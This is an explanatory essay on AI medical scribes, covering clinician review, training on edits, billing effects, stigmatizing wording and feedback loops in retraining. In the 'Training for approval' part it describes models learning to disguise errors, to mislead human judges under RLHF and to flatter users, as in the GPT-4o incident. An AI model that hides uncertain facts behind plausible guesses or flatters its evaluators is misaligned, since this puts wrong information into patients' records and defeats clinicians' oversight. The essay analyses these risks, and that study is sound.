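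Review can also work very well. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, cite a study of notes made with speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so readers notice them. But language models write fluently even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that this fluency increases automation bias, though none of the studies it identified had tested that directly.

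Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements, because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented, while omissions amounted to 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. When the doctor overlooks an omission, there is no word for a training method to penalize. Supervised fine-tuning on the signed note then makes the model more likely to leave out the same kind of detail.

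None of these experiments measured how many errors doctors catch in a scribe's draft of a visit they conducted themselves. Remembering the visit should help them catch more, at least if they review the draft soon afterwards, but having many notes to review probably makes them catch fewer.

### Busy clinics and months of use

These experiments did not vary workload or time of day, so they can't show whether clinicians miss more errors at the end of a long day. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, states that reviewers do worse under real workflow pressure. That is plausible, but the study had clinicians rate drafts and did not test the effect of pressure.

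The Swedish data do show what happens over months of use. If clinicians gradually came to trust the scribe and stopped checking, one might expect them to edit less and leave more drafts untouched. Neither happened. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds in each clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards, and the share of drafts without edits was 42.4% and then 41.2%. (These don't fit the overall figures of 93 seconds and 37%, so the researchers must have calculated them differently.)

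This is weak evidence that clinicians stayed alert. The software measures the time from the first edit to the last, so it doesn't record how long a doctor reads before changing anything. A doctor who studies a draft for three minutes and finds nothing wrong has an editing time of zero, as does one who never opens it. Also, clinicians who stopped using the scribe early appear only in the first period. The software enforces a review period before a draft can go into the patient's record, but a doctor can let that time pass without reading the draft.

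How hard it is to make a change also affects which errors stay in. In Sweden, editing took about twice as long on a phone as on a desktop computer. Three of the Indian ophthalmologists answered questions on their phones in one session, against instructions, and found it cumbersome to correct text there. A doctor might fix a slightly wrong phrase on a desktop but leave it on a phone, and the edit pair would not show why.

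Prompts can make reviewers more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored significantly higher than physicians who saw only the advice. The traffic light gave them new information as well as a reason to pay attention, so the trial can't show whether the other physicians missed errors through lack of care or lack of knowledge.

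### Few clinicians report what they find

Clinicians' written comments might reveal what their edits miss, but physicians in one study rarely wrote them. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, collected comments at the University of California, San Francisco, where 470 physicians used Abridge's scribe in 50,123 encounters between June 2024 and October 2025. They found 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 encounters. Only 55 physicians had written any, and one of them had written 151, almost a third of the total.

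The researchers used a program to group the comments by subject and set aside 77 that didn't concern safety. Of the remaining 390, the largest group (72) was about medication errors, such as wrong doses or misspelled drug names. The next largest (67) was about sleep medicine, including missing phone numbers for sleep centers, and seems to come mostly from one sleep specialist who commented often. When the researchers limited every physician to ten comments, a smaller group about sleep disorders still appeared. A company that set its priorities by counting comments might put a lot of work into sleep clinics because of one user.

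A rough comparison shows that many serious errors go unreported. In Taylor's pilot at Davis, 2.5% of the rated drafts, by the lower of two published estimates, had an error that physicians considered seriously dangerous if left uncorrected. At that rate, the San Francisco encounters would have produced about 1,250 such drafts. That is roughly three times the number of safety comments, many of which concerned smaller matters. The gap is large, although the two hospitals' drafts may well have differed in quality.

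Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it, so a lack of comments doesn't mean a lack of safety concerns. Edits would reveal those errors, but an error the physician never noticed appears in neither the edits nor the comments.

### Obvious errors and subtle ones

Reviewers are less likely to notice an error that looks plausible. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives two examples from a Dutch clinic, where the scribe changed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, to "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol to a statement that the patient reported no fun. A cardiologist would be unlikely to miss either, though the second might go unnoticed in a psychiatric note. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* mentions a draft that described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not.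 Because the word is ordinary in psychiatric notes, the doctor has to compare the draft with what happened in the consultation to catch the error.

As an invented example, suppose that drafts average 0.10 obvious errors and 0.10 subtle ones per note, and that clinicians catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They would then correct 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11 errors per note and leave 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09 in the signed note.

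Now suppose that a newly trained model makes no obvious errors. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Model | Obvious errors per draft | Subtle errors per draft | Errors corrected per note | Errors left in the signed note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Obvious errors disappear | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Obvious errors become subtle | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

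Clinicians make far fewer corrections in both cases, so a company that tracks edits would report a success. In the last row, however, the drafts contain as many errors as before, and the signed notes contain 78% more.

A real model would probably fall somewhere between these two cases, removing some obvious errors and replacing others with subtle ones. Signed notes get worse once the share of obvious errors that become subtle exceeds this value:

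> (1 − share of obvious errors caught) / (1 − share of subtle errors caught) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125

If more than one in eight obvious errors becomes a subtle one, patients' records end up with more errors than before, even if the rest disappear. The threshold is low because clinicians were already catching most of the obvious errors, so removing them from the drafts prevents few errors in the signed notes. If clinicians caught a third of the subtle errors, about the rate in Biro's experiment, the threshold would rise to 15%.

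Supervised fine-tuning on signed notes would not necessarily cause such a shift. In the example, the signed notes average 0.01 obvious and 0.08 subtle errors each. Review has removed some errors of both kinds, so a model that made errors at exactly those rates would write better drafts than the old one, although the subtle share of its errors would rise from half to eight in nine.

Training that penalizes edits is more worrying, because it can reward a model for disguising an error. Suppose the recording is unclear where the doctor names a dose. If the model writes "dose unclear", the doctor always has to fill in the number, so 100 such notes lead to 100 corrections and no wrong doses. If the model instead writes a common dose that is right 60% of the time, and doctors catch 20% of the wrong ones, they make eight corrections in 100 notes and sign 32 wrong doses. The training would favor guessing,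 because it leads to less than a tenth as many edits.

Supervised fine-tuning also encourages guessing in this case. The doctors have filled in every dose before signing, so no target text lists a dose as unknown.

### Training for approval

A case outside medicine gives some reason to take this risk seriously. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. The usual tests and a small user trial had looked good before the release, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

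Chatbot users may enjoy flattery, but clinicians presumably don't want a wrong dose in a note. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment that is closer to the problem with notes. Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long texts and write computer programs, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often than before training.

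*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians were more likely to agree with a diagnosis after reading a language model's explanation of it, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors. The study examined the explanations' effect on physicians and did not train a model on their agreement.

Nobody appears to have shown that training on edits makes a medical scribe's errors harder to notice. The danger could be smaller for scribes than for Wen's models, because a note mostly restates a conversation that the doctor heard, and a company can compare it with the transcript. But the published experiments on learning from edits could hardly have detected the effect. Jeong's simulated editor was a language model that had a doctor's finished summary to compare each draft against and was under no time pressure. Misra's "weak" users did leave flaws in,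 but they chose at random which ones to correct, so every kind of flaw was corrected in some of the training examples. Clinicians are more likely to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly, and a model trained on their edits would get few or no corrections of those errors.

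## Whose habits and incentives can a model pick up?

Clinicians also make edits that don't correct errors. One doctor turns a paragraph into bullet points, another softens a diagnosis in case the patient sues, and a third adds a phrase because the insurer looks for it. If a company trains a model on their signed notes, these habits can turn up in drafts for doctors who don't have them.

### Layout, abbreviations and level of detail

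Jeong and colleagues count bullet points, abbreviations and the order in which a doctor lists a patient's problems as personal choices, along with some cuts and some expressions of doubt.

The model can't see a doctor's preferences, just as it can't see the late creatinine result. Suppose 60% of doctors sign notes in bullet points and 40% sign prose, and the model doesn't know whose draft it is writing. After supervised fine-tuning, it gives bullet points a probability of 0.6. Software that always picks the more probable layout will get 40% of drafts wrong. Software that samples from these probabilities will get 48% wrong (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), and every doctor will receive a mix of the two layouts. Unlike the creatinine result, the doctor's name is available before the visit, so the developer can give it to the model.

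Differences between specialties make it harder to divide edits into personal and global ones. Most rheumatologists want a note to state how active the disease is, but most other doctors don't need this. Jeong and colleagues' definition of a personal edit includes the preferences of subgroups, so their stricter filter could remove the additions that rheumatologists complain about having to make. Sorting edits by specialty before filtering them would keep these additions.

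### How a few heavy editors can dominate

Cho and colleagues' figures from Irvine show roughly how unevenly clinicians contribute. The table assumes that each of the 207 clinicians edited 100 sections.

| Group | Clinicians | Lay terms removed per section (net) | Total removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 175 | 16.5 | 288,750 | 44% |
| Heavy editors | 28 | 133.2 | 372,960 | 56% |
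| No change | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

On this measure, 13.5% of the clinicians did more than half the editing. Removed lay terms are only a proxy for all edits, and the real clinicians did not all edit the same number of sections. A heavy editor who also used the scribe more than colleagues would account for an even larger share of the edits.

The effect on the model depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a surprising word adds far more to the loss than an expected one. In the knee example, the surprising word added 3.0 and the expected word 0.02. At those values, a 200-word note with four surprising words adds about 16 to the loss, while a rewritten note of the same length with 100 surprising words adds 302, about as much as 19 lightly edited notes.

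DPO can give a small minority even more influence. Suppose 100 doctors sign 100 notes each, and five of them always change "The patient" to "Pt". In supervised fine-tuning, "Pt" appears in only 5% of the notes, so "The patient" remains the more probable wording. In DPO, 500 pairs favor "Pt" and none favor "The patient". The other 95 doctors were content with "The patient", but leaving it unchanged hardly affects DPO, so the model may end up writing "Pt" for everyone.

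Edit distance would handle this case better in principle, since 95 doctors would have to change "Pt" back. But the old drafts never contained "Pt", so the developer has no record of whether those doctors would change it, and many might not bother.

### Wording that stigmatizes patients

Some habits affect how other clinicians see the patient. In *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes by 138 physicians and found five ways the physicians expressed negative feelings about patients, including disapproval, stereotyping and discrediting what the patient had said.

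*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites earlier research that found the term "substance abuser" provokes more negative attitudes in clinicians than "substance use disorder" and makes appropriate treatment less likely. The paper also argues that AI-generated notes will carry over the biases of the human-written texts used in training, but it does not measure this.

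*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* found stigmatizing language in 21.4% of 66,297 drafted sections before clinicians edited them and in 24.0% afterward, a net increase of about 1,700 sections. The study matched words against a list, so it could miss a sentence that casts doubt on a patient in ordinary words, such as "she insists the pain is worse".

The drafts already contained stigmatizing language in 21.4% of sections, and a model that reproduced the rate in the signed notes would raise this modestly, to 24.0%. DPO could raise the rate further, just as it could spread "Pt", because it learns mainly from changes, and clinicians added stigmatizing terms more often than they removed them. Nobody has reported training a scribe on these pairs and counting the terms afterwards.

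Filtering out unsupported edits would not help much. Suppose a doctor changes "has alcohol use disorder" to "is an alcoholic". The conversation supports both versions, so the filter keeps the change. Jeong and colleagues' stricter filter would reverse it if the tagger labeled it personal, but the tagger agreed with experts on only 52% of those judgments. The definition of a personal edit is also a problem, because if most clinicians wrote "alcoholic", the edit would count as global and pass as a general improvement.

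### Caution in case of a lawsuit

The Irvine interviews showed that doctors who hedge for legal protection use the same words as doctors who are unsure. Training a model on their pooled notes would spread the legal hedges to everyone's notes.

Suppose two doctors each record 100 diagnoses and have real doubts about ten. The first hedges only those ten. The second also hedges 30 of the other 90 out of legal caution. In the pooled notes, 30 of the 180 diagnoses made without real doubt are hedged, or one in six. If a model can tell from the transcripts which diagnoses are in doubt, but not which doctor is worried about lawsuits, and it matches the pooled rate, it will hedge 25 of the first doctor's next 100 diagnoses, including 15 that the doctor doesn't doubt.

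If the doctor leaves the other 15 in, a colleague who reads "possible lupus" may order tests for a disease the doctor had already ruled out. The second doctor will find too few hedges in the drafts and keep adding more.

There is little evidence on whether this happens, and the training experiments hardly tested it. Changes in confidence made up only 1.0% to 1.3% of the content operations in Jeong and colleagues' simulated edits.

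### Have scribes raised bills?

US doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, and higher levels pay more. For patients a practice already knows, the codes run from 99211 to 99215. Since 2021, the level has depended on how complex the medical decisions were or how much time the visit took, and hardly at all on the length of the history. A phrase in the assessment can therefore affect the bill more than a page about the patient's symptoms. "Coding intensity" means how high the billed levels are.

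Advisory Board (2026) lists several ways a scribe can increase what doctors earn. Fuller notes can support a higher billing level, the software may suggest codes that the doctor would have left out, and doctors who spend less time typing can see more patients. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told the outlet that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes are increasing coding intensity.

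Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* used insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes. The table shows the share of visits billed at the two highest levels in 2018 and 2024.

| Health system | Established patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% → 67.2% | 51.3% → 64.8% |
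| B | 40.9% → 52.7% | 42.9% → 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% → 72.9% | 60.5% → 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% → 60.2% | 44.5% → 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% → 64.6% | 47.5% → 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% → 57.7% | 43.7% → 60.2% |

These increases are large, but the study has no comparison group of systems without scribes, and most of the period came before scribes were common. The billing rules also changed partway through. But the share of high-level visits by established patients kept rising between 2021 and 2024 in every category of diagnosis, so the rule change can't easily explain the whole increase.

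Trilliant's earlier research suggests how much billing at higher codes might have risen without scribes. Across physician offices, the share of visits billed as 99214, the second-highest code for established patients, rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That increase of 6.5 percentage points compares with 7 to 12 points for the top two codes in the six systems. The periods and codes differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the effect of scribes.

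A study at the University of California, San Francisco, used data from 2023 to April 2025 to compare physicians' output before and after they started using an AI scribe. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, published by Becker's Physician Leadership, reports an extra 0.8 visits and 1.81 relative value units (RVUs) per physician per week. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, uses these units of work to calculate payment. At Medicare rates, the gain is worth about $3,044 a year per physician.

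Extra visits could account for most of the 1.81 additional RVUs. They would supply 1.6 if each was worth two RVUs, but less than half the increase if each was worth one, in which case higher codes or more services per visit would have to explain the rest. The UCSF researchers acknowledge that their study cannot separate additional services from changes in coding, and that the physicians were volunteers who adopted the tool early. They found no rise in denied claims, which is mildly reassuring, but an insurer can pay a claim without knowing whether the note is accurate.

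The largest published estimate, reported in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, links about $2.3 billion of additional spending to more aggressive billing with AI, at least $1.67 billion of it for outpatients. It comes from Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics company that works with Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, and insurers have an interest in showing that providers overcharge. Attributing higher bills to AI is also difficult. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* describes two analyses of claims from March 2026 in which charts showed sicker patients but no matching change in treatment. Neither analysis claimed that AI was the cause. The article also reports that hospital stays billed to Medicare at the highest severity rose by almost 20% between 2014 and 2019, before ambient scribes arrived.

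The higher bills may come from doctors recording work they used to leave out, or from notes that make visits look more complex than they were. Trilliant favors the first explanation, and GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, an overview from the audit agency of the US Congress, lists more detailed summaries among the possible benefits of scribes. Charts that show sicker patients without more treatment would fit the second explanation, but they would also fit doctors starting to record minor conditions that needed no treatment. No one can tell which explanation is right from the claims data without also comparing notes with recordings.

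Some insurers already lower claims automatically. According to HCC Buddy, Cigna has reduced many claims at the two highest billing levels by one level since October 2025, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. This gives doctors another reason to add supporting phrases, whether or not the visit was complex, and those phrases may enter the next set of training data.

These studies all measured bills or output, and none examined edits or how the scribes' models had been trained. A scribe could raise bills in every way that Advisory Board lists without learning anything from edits. The idea that a model could learn to write notes that raise bills is an inference from how training works.

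### What a model could learn from one phrase

Suppose a draft contains this line about a patient with high blood pressure, who takes the drug lisinopril:

> Hypertension. Continue lisinopril.

The doctor signs:

> Hypertension, not at goal. Continue lisinopril.

The coding rules treat a chronic illness as stable only if the patient has reached the treatment goal. A visit for one stable illness with a continued prescription normally supports code 99213. If the patient has not reached the goal, the visit can support 99214. Trilliant gives $10 to $40 as an example of the difference in payment between codes.

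Suppose that in 100 visits the doctor remarks that the blood pressure is "a bit high today". In 70, the patient's home readings are also high and the patient is above the goal. Doctors add the phrase to the note in 60 of these visits and forget it in 10. In the other 30, the home readings are fine and the doctors add nothing. The transcripts don't mention home readings.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model gives the phrase a probability of 0.60. Software that always picks the most probable wording will put it in the drafts for all of the next 100 such visits. If doctors delete it from ten of the 30 drafts where it is wrong, 90 signed notes will contain it, compared with 60 before. Ten of the 30 extra notes record something that doctors used to forget, and 20 support a charge that the visit did not justify. An analyst with only the claims would see 30 more visits at the higher level. More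 complete notes and unjustified charges would each explain part of that increase.

What the model does with other patients depends on the pattern it has picked up. The same edits fit several.

| Pattern the model might learn | Doctor says the patient is above the goal | Doctor says the patient has reached the goal | Doctor says the patient's diabetes is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not at goal" when the doctor says so | Adds it correctly | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
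| Add "not at goal" whenever a blood pressure drug continues | Adds it correctly | Adds it wrongly | Leaves it out |
| Describe any continuing illness as poorly controlled | Adds it correctly | Adds it wrongly | Adds "poorly controlled" wrongly |

Training notes in which doctors left out the phrase would make the second and third patterns less likely, if the transcripts made the reason clear. DPO would not benefit in this way, because a doctor who is content with the shorter line leaves it unchanged.

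A filter for ungrounded edits might catch "not at goal" here, since "a bit high today" hardly supports it. It would not catch the neurosurgeon's edit recording weeks of physical therapy for the insurer if the patient mentioned the therapy. Labeling edits as personal or global does not help either when an employer asks for them. A billing department can ask every doctor in a hospital to add the same phrase, which then looks like an edit most clinicians want.

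Trilliant argues that fraud is unlikely to explain its figures because that would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But a vendor that trained one model on edits from many hospitals could spread a billing habit among them without anyone intending it. Trilliant's research chief told TechTarget that the effect of these tools on billing depends on how they are tuned, and training on edits is one way to tune them.

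### A separate profile for each clinician

A company can avoid some of these problems by storing each clinician's preferences in a separate profile instead of in the shared model. Only the five doctors out of 100 who write "Pt" would then get it in their AI-generated notes.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, by Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth, gives the best evidence that one style can't suit everyone. It concerns replies to patients' messages, where clinicians have more freedom than in notes. The researchers trained a language model to compare a draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It counts the clinician's sentences that the draft already covers (M), those the clinician would have to add (A) and those left in the draft that the clinician would delete (D). The score is:

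> F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose a draft has eight sentences and the clinician wants five, two of which are already in the draft. That makes two matches (M), three additions (A) and six deletions (D), for a score of 4/13, or 0.31. The paper describes this as a 31% reduction in editing. That is correct if the alternative is to delete all eight sentences and write five new ones, which takes 13 operations instead of nine. But a clinician who starts with an empty page has only five sentences to write, so a positive score does not mean the draft saves time.

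The researchers had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages to see how much clinicians differ. They scored each reply as if it were a draft for the other two clinicians. They also scored whether replies covered the same topics, such as offering a plan or asking about symptoms. The table compares these scores with those of AI drafts on a set of 100 messages.

| Source of the draft | Score for content | Score for topics |
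|---|---|---|
| Three small models, without adaptation | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| The same models, fine-tuned on 144,000 earlier messages and replies | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| The same models, after preference learning on replies improved topic by topic | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the topics explained in the prompt | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Another clinician | 0.24 | 0.62 |

By this measure, a colleague's reply is no better as a draft than Gemini's. The researchers conclude that further gains will require fitting models to individual clinicians. Their results are a good reason to try this, but they trained the adapted models on many clinicians' replies together, and nobody edited any of the drafts in practice.

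The paper reports a 33% gain from building the general list of topics into prompts or training, and a score of 26% for Gemini with that list in its prompt. Dartmouth's press release instead says that fitting AI to each physician's way of writing can make drafts 33% more accurate and cut editing by 26%.

The fine-tuned models in the experiment may have learned to leave out what clinicians skip when they are in a hurry. Advice on what to do if symptoms get worse appeared in 22% of the clinicians' replies, 18% of the unadapted models' drafts and only 2% of drafts after supervised fine-tuning. The training replies came from ordinary working days, whereas clinicians wrote two of the three test sets as paid work and followed the list of topics. For one of those sets, the researchers asked them what they would include with unlimited time.

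Clinicians also disagree about whether to give such advice. The score between clinicians was only 0.06, and some of them said that backup plans burden patients more than they help. Drafts written from a profile of one of those clinicians would always omit the advice, whereas a general draft might have reminded the clinician to consider it.

Profiles can preserve worse habits in the same way. If a doctor calls patients "alcoholics" or adds "not at goal" too readily, the software will learn to write this into its drafts. The doctor then has no reason to edit them, so the edits no longer reveal the habit even though it remains in the notes. Someone else could at least check a written profile like those CIPHER produces.

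Individual clinicians also supply little data. The Irvine pairs that Cho and colleagues studied average about 144 visits per clinician. That is enough to learn that someone writes "Pt", but not how they describe a disease they see twice a year.

### A format that doctors agree on

Another approach is to settle the style before training. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), Wang, Gao and colleagues wanted to train a small model, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, on a public collection of 207 doctor-patient dialogues with notes. They found that the notes varied too much in format, style and quality to serve as a standard, especially in the assessment and plan. A panel of internal medicine physicians therefore agreed on a simple "best practice" format, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote new notes in that format to replace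 the originals in training. Gemini also wrote another 1,291 dialogues and their notes in the same format.

The researchers trained LLaMA-Clinic on Gemini's notes and then on physicians' choices between the model's own drafts. Three physicians then rated its notes on 40 dialogues without knowing who or what had written each note. Each physician rated every note separately, and 90.4% of the ratings for LLaMA-Clinic's notes were acceptable or better for completeness, accuracy and readiness for real use. For the assessment and plan, its readiness score was 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for physicians' notes. The researchers say such small differences probably don't matter in practice. Gemini's notes scored highest.

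The model is now obsolete, and a current one could follow such a format from a prompt. Choosing a format in advance still makes sense because doctors can discuss and change a written standard, whereas a style learned from pooled edits depends on who edited most. But the panel chose only the format, and the wording came from Gemini, so the model learned Gemini's habits instead of the original writers'.

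A common format also suits some doctors better than others. Internists designed this one, and two internists and a family doctor judged the results. A hand surgeon who needs measurements for each finger would want a different format, so each specialty would probably need its own. Within that format, a profile could still store harmless choices such as writing "Pt" or using bullet points.

The choice of panel also matters for billing. If a hospital's billing staff help design the format, it may include a field for whether each illness is at goal. This field could remind doctors to record something true that they often forget, but a model trained to complete every field would fill it in even when nobody mentioned the goal during the visit.

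## What happens when a model's drafts shape the notes it later learns from?

When a developer retrains a scribe on signed notes, the scribe is trained partly on its own words, because clinicians made those notes by correcting its drafts. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data later used to train it or its successor. A scribe can be part of three such loops.

### Anchoring, retraining and the patient's record

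Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point. In the anchoring loop, a clinician reads a draft, changes what stands out and signs the rest, so the signed note resembles the draft more than a note written from scratch would. If clinicians get used to how drafts read, they may find less to change in later drafts. This can happen even if nobody retrains the model.

In the retraining loop, the model drafts notes, clinicians edit and sign them, and the developer trains the next model on the signed notes. Wording that clinicians leave unchanged in one round is then likely to appear in the next round's drafts.

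The record loop occurs within a single patient's chart. A draft contains a false statement, and the clinician misses it and signs the note, so it becomes part of the chart. At a later visit, software that reads the chart repeats the statement in a new draft. The statement then appears supported when the new draft is checked against the chart. Lee calls this "laundered history" in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026.

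### Do clinicians stay close to the draft?

In Yao and colleagues' data, edited notes were far closer to the AI drafts than were notes people wrote without seeing the drafts. Much of that difference is harmless, since a doctor has no reason to replace one good sentence with another. But it means the model chose most of the wording in the edited notes, and probably much of what they mention.

Drafts may also affect what doctors leave out. *Ambient scribe in general practice* compared an AI scribe's notes with notes that general practitioners had written themselves. The scribe's notes were longer in most sections but recorded fewer symptom variables. The software often failed to summarize the physical examination because doctors hadn't said enough of it aloud. The doctors added findings by hand, but the finished notes still recorded fewer findings than the notes written without the scribe.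 This is possibly because a doctor with an empty page has to write something about the examination, whereas a draft can look finished without it.

Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, showed the workshop some of her lupus notes. Before she had a scribe, her assessment explained why she wanted to reduce the patient's steroids, what a swelling on the forehead might be, and what to do if each step failed. The assessment in the scribe note was a list of doses and referrals. She doesn't use the scribe for that section, because writing it is part of how she thinks a case through. She chose the examples and the visits differed, so they illustrate a loss of reasoning but don't show how common it is.

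Length is easier to measure, and the results conflict. Yazdany reported that the average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, about 5%. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of six studies, found increases of 30 to 50 words per entry, or 542 characters in some cases. But *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* linked scribe use to notes 690 characters shorter, after adjusting for differences between patients and clinicians. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* points out that a shorter note may be more efficient or may omit something important.

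The state of the notes before AI drafting probably matters. *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, 2025) describes how bulky templates and blocks of data made notes longer once hospitals adopted electronic records. In *Who Is the Author of a Clinical Note?*, a physician who writes as drtattvamnair reports that most of the average note was already in the chart before the visit, with a line or two added. That is one reader's impression. Copied text also forms a feedback loop, which an AI scribe that writes from the day's conversation could weaken if doctors stop copying old notes forward.

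### How a phrase can spread

Take the line "Return precautions discussed", which records that the doctor told the patient which symptoms should bring them back. Suppose the current model puts it in a share *s* of drafts. Clinicians delete it from a fraction *r* of the drafts that contain it and add it to a fraction *a* of those that don't. If the next model reproduces the share in the signed notes, its drafts will contain the line this often:

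> next share = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Let *s* be 10%, *r* 5% and *a* 2%. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 contain the line, and clinicians delete it from five. The other 900 lack it, and clinicians add it to 18. The line therefore appears in 113 signed notes, or 11.3%. It spreads even though clinicians are more likely to delete it than to add it, because nine times as many drafts lack the line as contain it.

| Rounds of retraining | Share of notes with the line |
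|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 15.7% |
| 10 | 19.6% |
| 20 | 24.2% |
| 50 | 28.1% |

The share levels off when deletions and additions balance:

> final share = a / (a + r) = 0.02 / 0.07 = 28.6%

A line that started at 60% would end up at the same level. Each round closes 7% of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about ten rounds. That is less than a year if a company retrains monthly and about a decade if it retrains annually.

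The model rests on several assumptions, and changing them changes the outcome:

- **The software samples its wording.** If it always picks the more probable option, a line found in 10% of notes disappears from the drafts, and only the 2% that clinicians add remain. A line found in 60% goes into every draft and stays in 95% of signed notes. Notes become more uniform either way.
- **Clinicians edit at constant rates.** If they tire of the line and delete it 20% of the time, it levels off at 9%. If they get used to it and delete it only 1% of the time, it reaches 67%.
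- **The developer trains only on notes that began as drafts.** Suppose half the training notes come from clinicians who write without a scribe, and 10% of those contain the line. It then levels off at 11%. If only a fifth of the notes come from such clinicians, it levels off at 14%.
- **Training follows the overall share.** DPO learns from the changes, and in the first round 18 edits favor the line while five oppose it. It could therefore spread the line faster.

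The example also treats every patient alike, but the line should appear only if the doctor gave the advice. Whether the loop does harm depends largely on how well the model can identify visits where the doctor gave it.

### What happens when nobody corrects the text

In the extreme case, which researchers call model collapse, models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare content and become repetitive. Chance alone can start this. If a model mentions a rare disease in one note out of 1,000 on average, a sample of 1,000 notes has a 37% probability of not mentioning it at all. A model with no other source on the disease than such a sample won't mention it either, and the disease can't reappear in later notes without outside information.

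According to *Position* (2025), the idea became widely known in 2024, when *Nature* published work by Shumailov and colleagues that predicted severe degradation. *Position* argues that such results deserve weight only if their assumptions are realistic. Those assumptions vary a great deal. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), one group found that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, while another proved that the drift stays limited if developers add synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it.

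*Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical paper, predicts that medical records will lose rare variation in the same way. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and had it write the same number of new ones. They trained a fresh copy only on those new reports, had it write the next set, and continued this way for four generations. The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample from the last generation.

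The researchers repeated the experiment on 790 clinical notes of various kinds. The real notes contained 656 different medical terms, and the four generations of synthetic notes contained 464, 379, 303 and 222, with the largest loss in the first generation.

A larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed in another way on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but the new words were largely irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A company that monitored only the variety of words in its notes would have mistaken this for an improvement.

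He and colleagues also had two physicians correct 100 discharge summaries written by successive generations of a model. The physicians changed 57% of the text when the model had learned from real summaries, 65% one generation later and an average of 88% in the last two generations. He and colleagues conclude that human review can't be relied on to filter out bad text. These figures hardly support that, since the physicians noticed the decline and rewrote the summaries. Reviewers in a busy clinic might leave more bad text uncorrected, though. Nobody then trained a model on the corrected summaries, which is what retraining on signed notes would involve.

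Mixing in real reports helped. The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text (1 is perfect). After four generations without real reports, GPT-2's perplexity on real reports was 211.5, which was 39 times the starting value. With 25% real reports in every round it was 8.2, and with 75% it was 6.2. Using up to five times as much synthetic text instead raised it to 346.6. The model trained with 25% real reports kept most of its ability to predict them, but it used only 43 different words in its own output.

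### Do corrections and new recordings prevent this?

An AI scribe is in a better position than GPT-2 was in these experiments, because every visit supplies a new recording and a clinician who was present corrects the draft. If clinicians keep adding a rare disease to the notes where it belongs, it can't disappear permanently from the training data.

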